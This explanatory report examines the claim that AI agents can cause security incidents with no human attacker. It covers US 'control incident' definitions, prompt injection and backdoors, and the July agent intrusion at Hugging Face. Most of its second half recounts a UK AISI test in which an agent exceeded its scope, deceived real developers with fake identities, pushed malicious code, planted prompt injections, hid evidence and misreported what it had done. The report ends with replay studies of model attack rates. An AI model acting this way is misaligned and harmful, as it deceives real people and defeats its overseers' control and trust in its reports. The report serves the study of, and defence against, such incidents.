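# The Argument That the Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker

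## The op-ed and the events behind it

In October 2026 Eurasia Review, an online journal of news and analysis, published an op-ed whose author argued that an AI agent can cause a security incident without an outside attacker, and that such incidents are now realistic. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools, so that it can take actions towards a goal as well as produce text.

The op-ed responded to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of voluntary practices from three US agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's 2026 term for advanced AI, and an "SI agent" in the document is an AI agent. The ten practices cover preparing for incidents,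 detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. The agencies call these events "control incidents". In its announcement, the NSA (2026) described a control incident as a significant action by an agent that has real-world effects and that the user did not intend.

As evidence, the op-ed's author cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous abilities. In those tests, a model from the AI company Anthropic used fake identities to deceive real people, according to *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

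The Institute is a more disinterested source than an AI company because it is a government tester with no model to sell. But a test is not ordinary use, and the US practices also concern training and testing, as their title indicates. The op-ed's conclusion extends beyond those settings. The NSA goes as far in its announcement, where it says control incidents can occur at any stage of development, testing or deployment, but it names no case from everyday use.

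### Agents, operators and tests

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to a program, called the harness, that can carry out what the model writes. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again to get the next command. This loop may run for a few steps or for thousands, until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or somebody stops it. Yang (2026), in *Who's watching the machines?*, a commentary from the Chinese magazine Beijing Review, contrasts agents, which plan the steps and carry them out themselves, with systems that only answer questions.

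Nobody writes those steps in advance. A conventional program deletes a file because a programmer wrote a rule for deleting files, whereas an agent with the goal of freeing disk space may delete the same file because the model produced that command at step forty. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the agent, such as an AI company testing its own model or a firm that uses an agent to process invoices. The operator chooses the agent's goal, tools and permissions, but not the steps it takes. An action counts as uninstructed when neither the operator nor any hostile source directed it.

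AI companies and government institutes test models for hacking ability because both criminals and defenders can use it. In a typical test, the tester sets up a target with a known weakness, tells the model to break in, and scores how far it gets. A fixed set of such tasks is called a benchmark. In July, advanced models that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into a real company's systems, according to VCU News, the news service of Virginia Commonwealth University.

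Testers run these exercises in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from real systems. Some sandboxes are more closed than others, because an agent may need, for example, to download a software package to do its task. Any such opening is a possible way out. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the US agencies want testers to look beyond the model to the harness, the host machine and the wider network, since each layer has controls that can block unauthorised internet access or reveal odd behaviour.

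Tests of this sort are awkward evidence for the op-ed's argument because the operator does tell the agent to hack, but doesn't tell it to hack anyone outside the sandbox. Whether a hack is a good test result or a control incident can depend on who owns the target machine and whether the agent had enough information to know that.

### July to October 2026

On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that it had found an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure, according to the timeline in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. On July 21, Yang notes, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible. CNN reported on the UK tests on August 10. By mid-October Anthropic, Google and Meta had also acknowledged that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. On October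 16 Johnson reported joint guidance from the three US agencies, probably the *Key Practices* that the NSA announced on October 20. The op-ed also appeared in October.

### Why defenders look for a hostile person

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in August that the word "cyberattack" brings to mind nation states and hacker groups, and that "we don't think about a company like OpenAI." The US broadcaster PBS quoted the remark in its account of the break-in.

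The habit is reasonable. Security teams spend much of their time on people who want money, secrets or disruption, and knowing the motive narrows an investigation, since a thief looks for data that will sell and a spy tries to stay unnoticed. Analysts keep files on known groups, with their usual tools and addresses, and match new intrusions against them. Ordinary software faults were handled separately. A program with a bug might crash or leak a file, but it did not search for a password when it was denied access. An agent can do that, because its operator runs it to try another route when one fails.

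Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, discusses this year's incidents alongside the 1988 Morris worm. On November 2 of that year, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program through a computer at MIT. He had designed it to exploit weaknesses in network security, and it worked better than he had planned. Within a day it spread to some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and many of them collapsed under the load. The response included a dedicated computer emergency response team, which made the worm one of the founding events of organised incident response.

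People at the time disagreed about what Morris was. According to an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, some experts said they would hire him, while a newspaper reader remarked on the irony of vendors blaming him for holes they had shipped. The essay treats OpenAI's agents as a "normal accident", a term from the sociology of technology for failures that complex systems produce in ordinary operation. The parallel is limited because Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers and released it on purpose, which nobody at OpenAI did with its agents.

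Hugging Face first described the July intrusion in the language of hostile campaigns. It wrote of "command-and-control", the channel through which an attacker steers machines remotely, and said the event matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. It did not yet know which model was involved. Scientific American sets that description beside OpenAI's later post, in which the company said it had found its own agent behind the attack "after investigating". Hugging Face's reading was reasonable given what it knew, because an agent sent by a criminal and one that has strayed from a test may leave much the same traces on the victim's machines. Only the operator's records can show which it was.

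The op-ed's phrase "no outside attacker" is ambiguous. It fits OpenAI, the operator, which had no intruder, but not Hugging Face, which had one from outside. A later opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), takes up the victim's side and objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. No hostile person was involved anywhere in the July chain of events, and the op-ed's claim is clearest when stated that way.

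In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, an essay from a talk he gave in August, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes between attacks on AI systems, attacks that people carry out with AI's help, and break-ins that an AI commits by itself, "not even maliciously". The op-ed concerns the last category, which Schneier considers the weirdest and potentially the most destabilising. Prompt injection falls outside that category. In a prompt injection, somebody hides hostile instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, and those instructions redirect what it does. The operator may see only its own agent misbehaving, but there is still a hacker, so such a case doesn't support the op-ed.

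### Three claims inside the argument

This report divides the op-ed's thesis into three claims that need different evidence: that incidents without an attacker happen, that they differ in kind from attacks, and that they are likely enough to plan for.

One well-documented case is enough to establish that such incidents happen. It needs a real system that an agent affected, a record of the agent's steps, and good grounds for ruling out that a person directed them. Hidden human direction, such as an injected instruction, a stolen account or an employee's order, would count against a case. So would finding that everything happened inside a simulation.

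The July break-in looks strong by this standard, because OpenAI named its own models when it would have been far more comfortable to blame an outsider. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed. The security scholar Whyte was more measured about how new this was. He told VCU News that in one important sense an AI model did hack a company on its own, but in another it did things that researchers have watched AI systems do for years.

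Some of the disagreement is over the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the important issues. The objection is fair, but the op-ed's claim doesn't depend on the word. It requires only that an agent took certain actions that nobody told it to take, whatever happened inside the model.

Whether these incidents differ in kind from attacks is harder to settle, partly because "in kind" can refer to the cause or to the remedy. In the passage Johnson quotes, the US agencies wrote that the incidents both show the importance of traditional cybersecurity principles and raise "novel considerations" for prevention, response and reporting. They attributed the novelty mainly to the systems' ability to act and to their advanced hacking skills.

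The difference is more likely to be real if the incidents have features that defences against people do not allow for. An agent may already hold passwords that its operator gave it. It may have no motive that would help an investigator guess its next move. Whoever can switch it off is probably a company willing to help, whereas a criminal would be in hiding. It would count against a real difference if familiar measures, properly applied, would have stopped the incidents.

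Several writers think this has already been shown. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented, and rejects the idea that the models outsmarted the people overseeing them. The experts in Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, hold that people can test AI models and largely control them with established security and policy choices. AI safety researchers, by contrast, have mostly seen the same events as a crisis of alignment, the effort to train models to pursue their developers' aims by means the developers accept. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe that reading and look for a middle ground between the two communities.

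The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Thallam's point is about prevention. A security gap explains how an agent got out of a sandbox, but not why the model produced the commands that took it through the gap. A reader could accept Thallam's account of the gap and still think the cause is new. The practical disagreement is over whether a new cause matters to defenders as long as existing security controls work, and that depends on how well those controls will hold up against more capable models.

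Whether such incidents are likely enough to plan for depends on how often they happen and how much harm they do, and the public numbers are poor. On September 9 Techdirt counted three major escapes from sandboxes. Ten days later Azhar wrote that OpenAI alone had identified six further incidents. According to Johnson, by October many researchers at the AI companies were saying that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. These figures don't contradict one another, because the first covers escapes that made the news, the second covers incidents that one company looked for and found, and the third is a guess about escapes nobody observed. None of them comes with the total number of agent runs, which matters because three incidents in a thousand runs would call for very different preparations than three in a billion.

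The sandbox escapes are also weak evidence about ordinary use because operators in cybersecurity tests often tell models to break into things. A high rate of straying in those tests is little guide to how an agent will behave when it books travel or files expense claims. Incidents involving agents on ordinary tasks at ordinary businesses would support the claim much better. A long period of such use with few incidents would count against it, but only if someone was in a position to notice them. Even specialists were slow to notice in July. PBS reports that Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion, and that OpenAI took longer still to realise that its own agents had caused it.

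## How US agencies define an incident with no attacker

Where the op-ed says "no outside attacker", the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA use the more exact term "control incident". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines this as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve either to define the agent's task or to keep humans able to oversee it.

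The definition requires that a limit fail, so it excludes ordinary mistakes. Suppose a firm lets an agent pay invoices of up to $5,000 without approval. If the agent misreads a figure and pays $900 instead of $90, it has made an error within its limits. If it splits a $9,000 invoice into two payments so that neither needs approval, it has bypassed a control, even though the firm owed the money. An agent that switched off the log of its own commands would compromise human oversight, even if it damaged nothing.

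The agencies' definition of a control incident does not require harm. They write that the actions "may or may not affect an external party", so an agent can cause a control incident by moving between its operator's own machines without affecting anyone else's. The definition also does not require a particular cause inside the model. A control incident can happen because the model is misaligned, meaning that it tends to pursue aims or use means that its developer or operator did not want, or because the operator gave it a vague instruction. This lets the agencies avoid taking a side in the dispute over the word "rogue".

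A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies include near-misses because these events can reveal a gap in the controls. For example, it might be a near-miss if a tester finds that a sandbox has an open internet connection the agent has not yet used.

Both terms cover agents in everyday use as well as in development and testing. But according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially those working with unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards.

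### Why a hijacked agent does not count

NIST, NSA and CISA call an agent's action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If a hacker takes control of an agent and directs its actions, those actions count as instructed, even if the operator never ordered them. In a footnote, the agencies give prompt injection and a deliberate backdoor as examples of adversarial direction.

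Prompt injection works because a model receives the operator's instructions, the web page it is reading and the email it is summarising as one stream of text. An attacker writes a command into the page, perhaps in white letters on a white background so that a human reader won't notice it. The command might tell the agent to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. If the model treats that text as part of its task, it produces the command and the harness runs it with the permissions that the operator granted, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a machine.

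A backdoor puts the hostile instruction in place earlier, during training. Someone with access to the training teaches the model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then to do something else. The agencies' footnote covers only intentional backdoors, so actions that result from a bad habit the model picked up by accident in training are still uninstructed.

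This footnote limits control incidents to those with no hostile person behind them, which is very close to the op-ed's claim. Without it, both an agent that obeyed a criminal's hidden text and an agent that strayed by itself would count, since the operator wanted neither.

A count of control incidents is an incomplete measure of the danger from agents because it excludes prompt injection, the problem that worried the industry most. In March 2026 NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on how to secure AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of those comments for the Technology Policy Institute, reports that prompt injection was the consensus top threat. Some commenters cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90 per cent of the time. The agencies still treat a successful injection as a cybersecurity incident, and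 existing guidance applies to it.

In its request for comments, NIST also asked about models that nobody has compromised but that still undermine security through misaligned objectives or "specification gaming", which means meeting a goal as literally stated, but in a way nobody wanted.

An incident is harder to classify when a request comes from someone who is neither the operator nor hostile. Suppose a supplier emails a firm to ask for "the full customer list", meaning the customers for one product, and the firm's agent reads the email and sends the list of all customers. Under the agencies' wording, the action is uninstructed, so it is a control incident if it is significant and breaks one of the firm's limits. That seems right because there is no hacker to look for, even though the supplier did ask for the list.

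The NSA's press release refers to the user's intent instead of the operator's instructions, which changes the result in such cases. A prompt injection produces actions that the user did not intend, so it would count under the press release but not under the formal definition. If a customer persuades a shop's agent to grant a refund that the shop forbids, that would count only under the formal definition, because the customer is the user and intended the refund. The press release also mentions "real-world impacts", while the formal text covers events that never leave the operator's own systems. The formal text is the better guide wherever the two differ.

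### Source and target

US law has defined an incident since 2014, when Congress added a definition to the rules on federal information security. NIST repeats it in SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, so it also reaches private security teams. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, an occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two tests. The first is that, "without lawful authority", it harms or is about to harm the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. The second is that it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

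The law defines integrity as guarding information against improper change or destruction, confidentiality as keeping to authorised restrictions on who may see it, and availability as timely and reliable access to it.

Neither test mentions an attacker. An employee who carelessly emails the payroll file to a stranger can cause an incident under this law, and so can an AI agent. The op-ed's claim therefore differs more from the habits of security teams, described earlier, than from the legal definition they work under.

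According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, both Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the existing federal definitions do not suit an authorised agent that causes harm. The problem is probably the phrase "without lawful authority". If an operator gives its agent a valid account and permission to use it, and the agent then deletes a database with that account, lawyers could dispute whether it lacked authority. The second test may still apply, but only if the deletion breaks a law or one of the listed kinds of policy.

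NIST, NSA and CISA explain in another footnote how the two definitions relate. They define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is information or a system that holds it, so a single event can be both. Their example is an agent that compromises a third party's information system without authorisation or direction.

They also list control incidents that might fall outside "cyber domains". An agent could operate machinery in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders without permission, make unauthorised financial transactions, or exploit a weakness or misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. The last item is a strange choice for a list of non-cyber incidents, since exploiting misconfigurations is a large part of hacking.

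The overlap is probably wider than those examples suggest. A control incident compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures, and the second statutory test already covers violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. If a firm's acceptable use policy forbids unapproved payments, the firm could call an agent's unapproved payment a cybersecurity incident under the plain wording of that test. The new category seems to add few events that the law didn't already cover. It is useful in practice because it records the source of the incident, which directs investigators to the operator, who holds the records and can stop the agent.

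### Six cases

The agencies' footnotes largely settle how to classify the first three cases below. The other classifications follow from the wording of the two definitions, assuming the agent's actions were significant.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a third party's system unasked | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes an unauthorised payment | Yes | Only if it endangers information or systems, or breaks the law or a listed policy |
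| A hidden instruction makes an agent leak data | No | Yes |
| A criminal directs an agent to attack a company | No | Yes |
| A control blocks an agent's unauthorised action just in time | Near-miss | Often, because an imminent threat is enough |
| An agent told to hack a test target hacks a real one | Yes, if it went beyond its instructions | Yes |

When an AI system breaks into a third party's computers without being asked to, the operator has had a control incident and the third party has had a cybersecurity incident. The third party cannot tell from its own machines that there has been a control incident. Hugging Face was in this position in July.

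Whether the payment case meets the definitions depends on how the agent got the money out. If it used payment access the firm had given it, and the firm's accounts recorded the transaction correctly, the information and systems are intact and only the money has moved. If it altered a supplier's bank details to make the payment go through, it damaged the integrity of the firm's records, and the event meets both definitions.

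The leak stays in the control category until somebody finds the attacker's hidden instruction in a page or email that the agent read. Before then, the operator sees only that its agent sent confidential files to a stranger, which would look the same if the agent had done so by itself.

A criminal who runs an agent is its operator. The agent does what the criminal tells it to do, however much autonomy it has in choosing the steps, so a fully automated attack campaign is not a control incident. If the criminal has instead taken over a firm's agent, the direction comes from an adversarial source, so that is not a control incident either.

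A blocked action could be logged as a near-miss under one definition and as an incident under the other. NIST, NSA and CISA separate near-misses from incidents, but under the statute an imminent danger is already an incident. The classification also depends on which control blocked the action. If an agent escapes its sandbox and a firewall then stops it from reaching the internet, the escape may itself be a control incident, which the firewall only kept from getting worse.

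The misdirected hack is the hardest of the six cases to classify, and several of this summer's real incidents resemble it. If the tester mistypes an address and the agent attacks the machine at that address, the machine's owner has had a cybersecurity incident, but there is no control incident because the agent did as it was told. It is a control incident if the tester names one target and forbids all others, and the agent attacks a different machine because that helps it finish the task.

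In the remaining version, the tester tells the agent that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The agencies list the exploitation of a human misconfiguration among their examples, so human error alone does not exclude an event from the category. But the agent has permission to attack everything it can reach, and that instruction arguably covers the real company too. The classification then depends on whether the tester had implicitly limited the agent to the simulation, and on how much evidence the agent had that it had left the simulation.

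### Where the wording is loose

The agencies give no threshold for "significant". They say severity may depend on factors such as the actions taken and the degree of impact, and they leave a system of severity scores to future work. In the meantime, they advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scores. This is understandable in a first version, but it means that two companies' agents could do the same thing and only one company would record a control incident. It also allows a company to record fewer incidents by setting a higher threshold.

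Vague terms can matter even in a voluntary document. In a June discussion of agent security standards in general, Wallsten and Oh Lam expected that any standard NIST published would probably become a benchmark in negligence cases and be used in government purchasing and insurance. A court or an insurer might then have to decide what "significant" means with little guidance from the agencies.

The word "implicit" is harder to drop, because nobody can write down everything an agent must not do. An operator who tells an agent to free disk space may not think to tell it to keep the backups. If only explicit limits counted, the operator who wrote the fewest rules would have the fewest control incidents, which would reward carelessness.

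The drawback of implicit limits is that an operator often discovers one after an agent has crossed it. An operator who gave poor instructions can then claim that the agent broke a limit the operator had always intended, and so blame the agent for the operator's own error. NIST, NSA and CISA partly address this by advising operators to give agents a clear task scope and clear restrictions. Writing down more in advance leaves less to argue about later, though the misdirected hack shows that a written scope can itself rest on a false belief about what the agent can reach.

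Mixed causes are the most serious difficulty for the op-ed's argument, because the category depends on ruling out a hostile person. Suppose an attacker uses hidden text to tell an agent to send a file to an outside address. The email tool blocks this, so the agent searches the operator's machines, finds an administrator's password and uses it to send the file another way. The attacker asked for the file to be sent, but not for the password search. The agencies' footnote treats actions "resulting from" an injection as instructed, which would cover everything the agent did. It also says that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which suggests that an injection might be a secondary cause of one, but the agencies offer no test for ranking causes.

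It is also unclear whether an agent is an adversarial source if it asks another firm's agent for data it should not have, and no person at either firm wanted it to. The agencies' definition allows for several agents in one incident, but the example of an injection assumes a human attacker behind the text.

To call an event a control incident, investigators have to show that no hostile instruction was present, which requires a record of everything the agent read and did. A deliberate backdoor may be even harder to rule out, because the instruction is in the model and won't appear in any log of what the agent read. In the first hours of an investigation, "control incident" can only be a working guess.

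### NIST's workshop in May

NIST had already distinguished between source and target at a workshop on May 14, two months before the Hugging Face break-in became public. In the invitation, it described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk".

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), NIST's opening presentation, proposed two categories. The first was "AI under attack", in which somebody compromises an AI system, including by prompt injection. The second was "misuse or malfunction", in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. This second category was very broad and included state hackers using AI accounts to run their operations, models that invent facts, sycophancy that encourages a user's delusions, and specification gaming.

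Under the agencies' May definition, a criminal directing an agent and an agent straying by itself would have fallen into the same category, because the AI does the damage in both cases. By October the agencies had separated the two according to who gave the instruction. They had also dropped the requirement of harm, which would have excluded most near-misses, and added the requirement that an agent compromise its operator's limits. A model that invents a fact has malfunctioned under the May definition, but it has not caused a control incident unless its actions also compromise those limits.

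In May, it was not obvious that a cybersecurity guide should cover agents acting on nobody's behalf. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, another NIST presentation from that day, listed the roles that AI can play in an incident: a victim or target, a deceiver, and a "force-multiplier", which might be an autonomous program that carries out an attacker's campaign. The deceiver and the force-multiplier each served either an attacker or a defender. Nelson also asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. The July break-in soon became one such example, and it did not fit any of those roles well.

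NIST published its account of the workshop, Internal Report 8621, in the autumn. The report sets no rules and reflects the views of more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. NIST's bulletin announcing it, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), says the report covers attacks on AI systems and also harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". That account treats all of these as part of incident management, whether or not a hostile person is involved.

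The bulletin's list of future work includes updating SP 800-61, improving monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. The control-incident definition needs that clarification because it refers throughout to a single operator. One company may have trained the model, a second built the agent and a third set it to work, and each may have imposed limits that the others never saw.

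## What AI agents did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

The op-ed's main evidence is an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed on August 4, 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations on the live internet during a hacking exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it.

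### The exercise

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with one it already used. A cyber range is a simulation of a real organisation's computer network. The agent has to break into it and retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges in a total of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35, and the other five models made the remaining 44.

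Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it too. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. AISI tests models this way to find out the most they can do. The incident was not a sandbox escape, because AISI had provided the route by which the agents reached the internet.

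AISI set few explicit limits on what the agents could do online. It did not tell them to keep the attack off the internet or to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, the task prompt also mistakenly implied that the agent had to go beyond the challenge's scope to solve it.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted a malicious change to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's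 *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, three days before anyone noticed it. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. Its general network monitoring caught the activity because an agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

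### What the agents did

The reviewers found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The other five models took none. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so AISI stresses that these were not 19 separate incidents.

That agent kept looking for a way into the range and eventually tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target may install. It searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and picked one whose maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, had nothing to do with AISI. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake accounts and submitted a change with malicious code hidden in it.

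It then posted endorsements of the change from its own fake accounts and emailed the developers under invented names, The Record reports. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. It left hidden instructions in other places for AI tools to pick up.

Those hidden instructions were prompt injections sent by an agent. If another firm's coding assistant had obeyed one, that firm's investigators would have found a hostile instruction and reasonably but wrongly concluded that a person had attacked them. The case is hard to classify because the US agencies' definition does not make clear whether an agent can be an adversarial source.

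A GitHub user publicly pointed out the malware. According to The Record, the agent then rewrote the history of its code to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious part had got in by accident. It arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look like independent opinions. It also considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

AISI had meant the runs to be separate, but agents found one another's traces on GitHub. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. The Record adds that agents shared login details, and that one wrote rules for the others to avoid using up a shared allowance of requests.

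Nine of the 43 runs went wrong, about one in five, but some of them may have done so because an earlier run had left accounts and instructions behind. The nine runs are not independent observations, and the rate for an isolated agent could well be lower.

### Harm

AISI says the most serious attempts failed and that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". Some actions had limited, contained effects. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for handling malware. In a follow-up post on October 23, AISI (2026) stated more firmly that the incident caused no real-world harm. The earlier wording, from August, seems safer because it is limited to what the investigators found.

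GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. It worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. The Cabinet Office, which now oversees AISI, did not immediately answer when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted law enforcement about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act.

The harm was low in large part because of luck and alert people. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A busier maintainer might have accepted the change.

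AISI considers the deception of real people the new element. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had previously documented models deceiving automated graders. AISI says this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

### AISI's explanation in August

According to AISI, the agent did all of this to complete its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but the challenge was hard and the agent kept trying new approaches, some of which involved real people. AISI also blamed its own choices, including the open internet access, the lack of live monitoring and the missing instructions. The mistake in the task prompt also contributed, but it cannot explain everything, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had the information it needed to solve the task properly.

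In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had treated its targets as real people or as characters in the exercise. The technical report called them "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The programmer Simon Willison quoted that phrase in a blog post the next day and remarked that "it happened again" (Willison, 2026).

The Record reports that the smaller model Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning interrupted its summary at one point with a statement that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, and then resumed. AISI thought this supported the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. This is weak evidence, because a model trained to refuse such topics would probably react to a deception plan whether its targets were real or fictional.

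### Replaying the incident

AISI's researchers returned to the question in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet, so the models' actions could not reach real people.

An agent on a long task eventually produces more text than its model can take in at once, so the harness has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from it and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

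Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, even with all 16 clarifications, it kept attacking in all 25 trials.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 trials. They were concerned that it continued at all, and a 12 per cent failure rate is high for such a plain rule. The result also suggests that the missing instruction mattered a great deal in July, since this one prohibition prevented most of the attacks that the 16 facts had failed to prevent. The comparison is imperfect because an operator would normally put such a rule in the original instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

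Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. Another was that the dates were in 2026, which was the correct year. Some reasons were circular, in that Mythos 5 assumed it was in an exercise that must have a way in, and concluded that the designers must have planted this one.

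Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", reasoning that leans towards whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They argue that inability cannot explain it, because Mythos 5 gave more of these bad reasons than less capable Anthropic models did. They also point out that every bad reason favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This second argument is less convincing, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and bad arguments are easier to notice when their conclusion is false. They acknowledge that their evidence that training causes this reasoning is indirect, since they lack information about how the companies train their models.

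### A hundred other scenarios

To see whether what happened in July was a one-off, the same researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them several times each. Every scenario named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it did not try.

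| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
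| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Some of the low figures are less reassuring in light of the last column. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt it. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text before finishing its runs, which probably lowered its figure.

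GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret because, in 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, but the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

The newer Anthropic models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may therefore have behaved better because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this or improved training explains the better behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

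The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in one of 300 runs here, but it frequently continued the attack when researchers placed it partway through the July incident. In its own simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of Mythos 5.1 runs and roughly 80 per cent of Mythos 5 runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. These tests measured different things, and a model that rarely starts such an attack may still continue one already under way.

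### Changes and replies

AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber ranges. It is giving the ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had, and is adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. It also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI published an update on the security work on October 1. It has arranged for METR to review the incident independently and is giving METR access to the transcripts.

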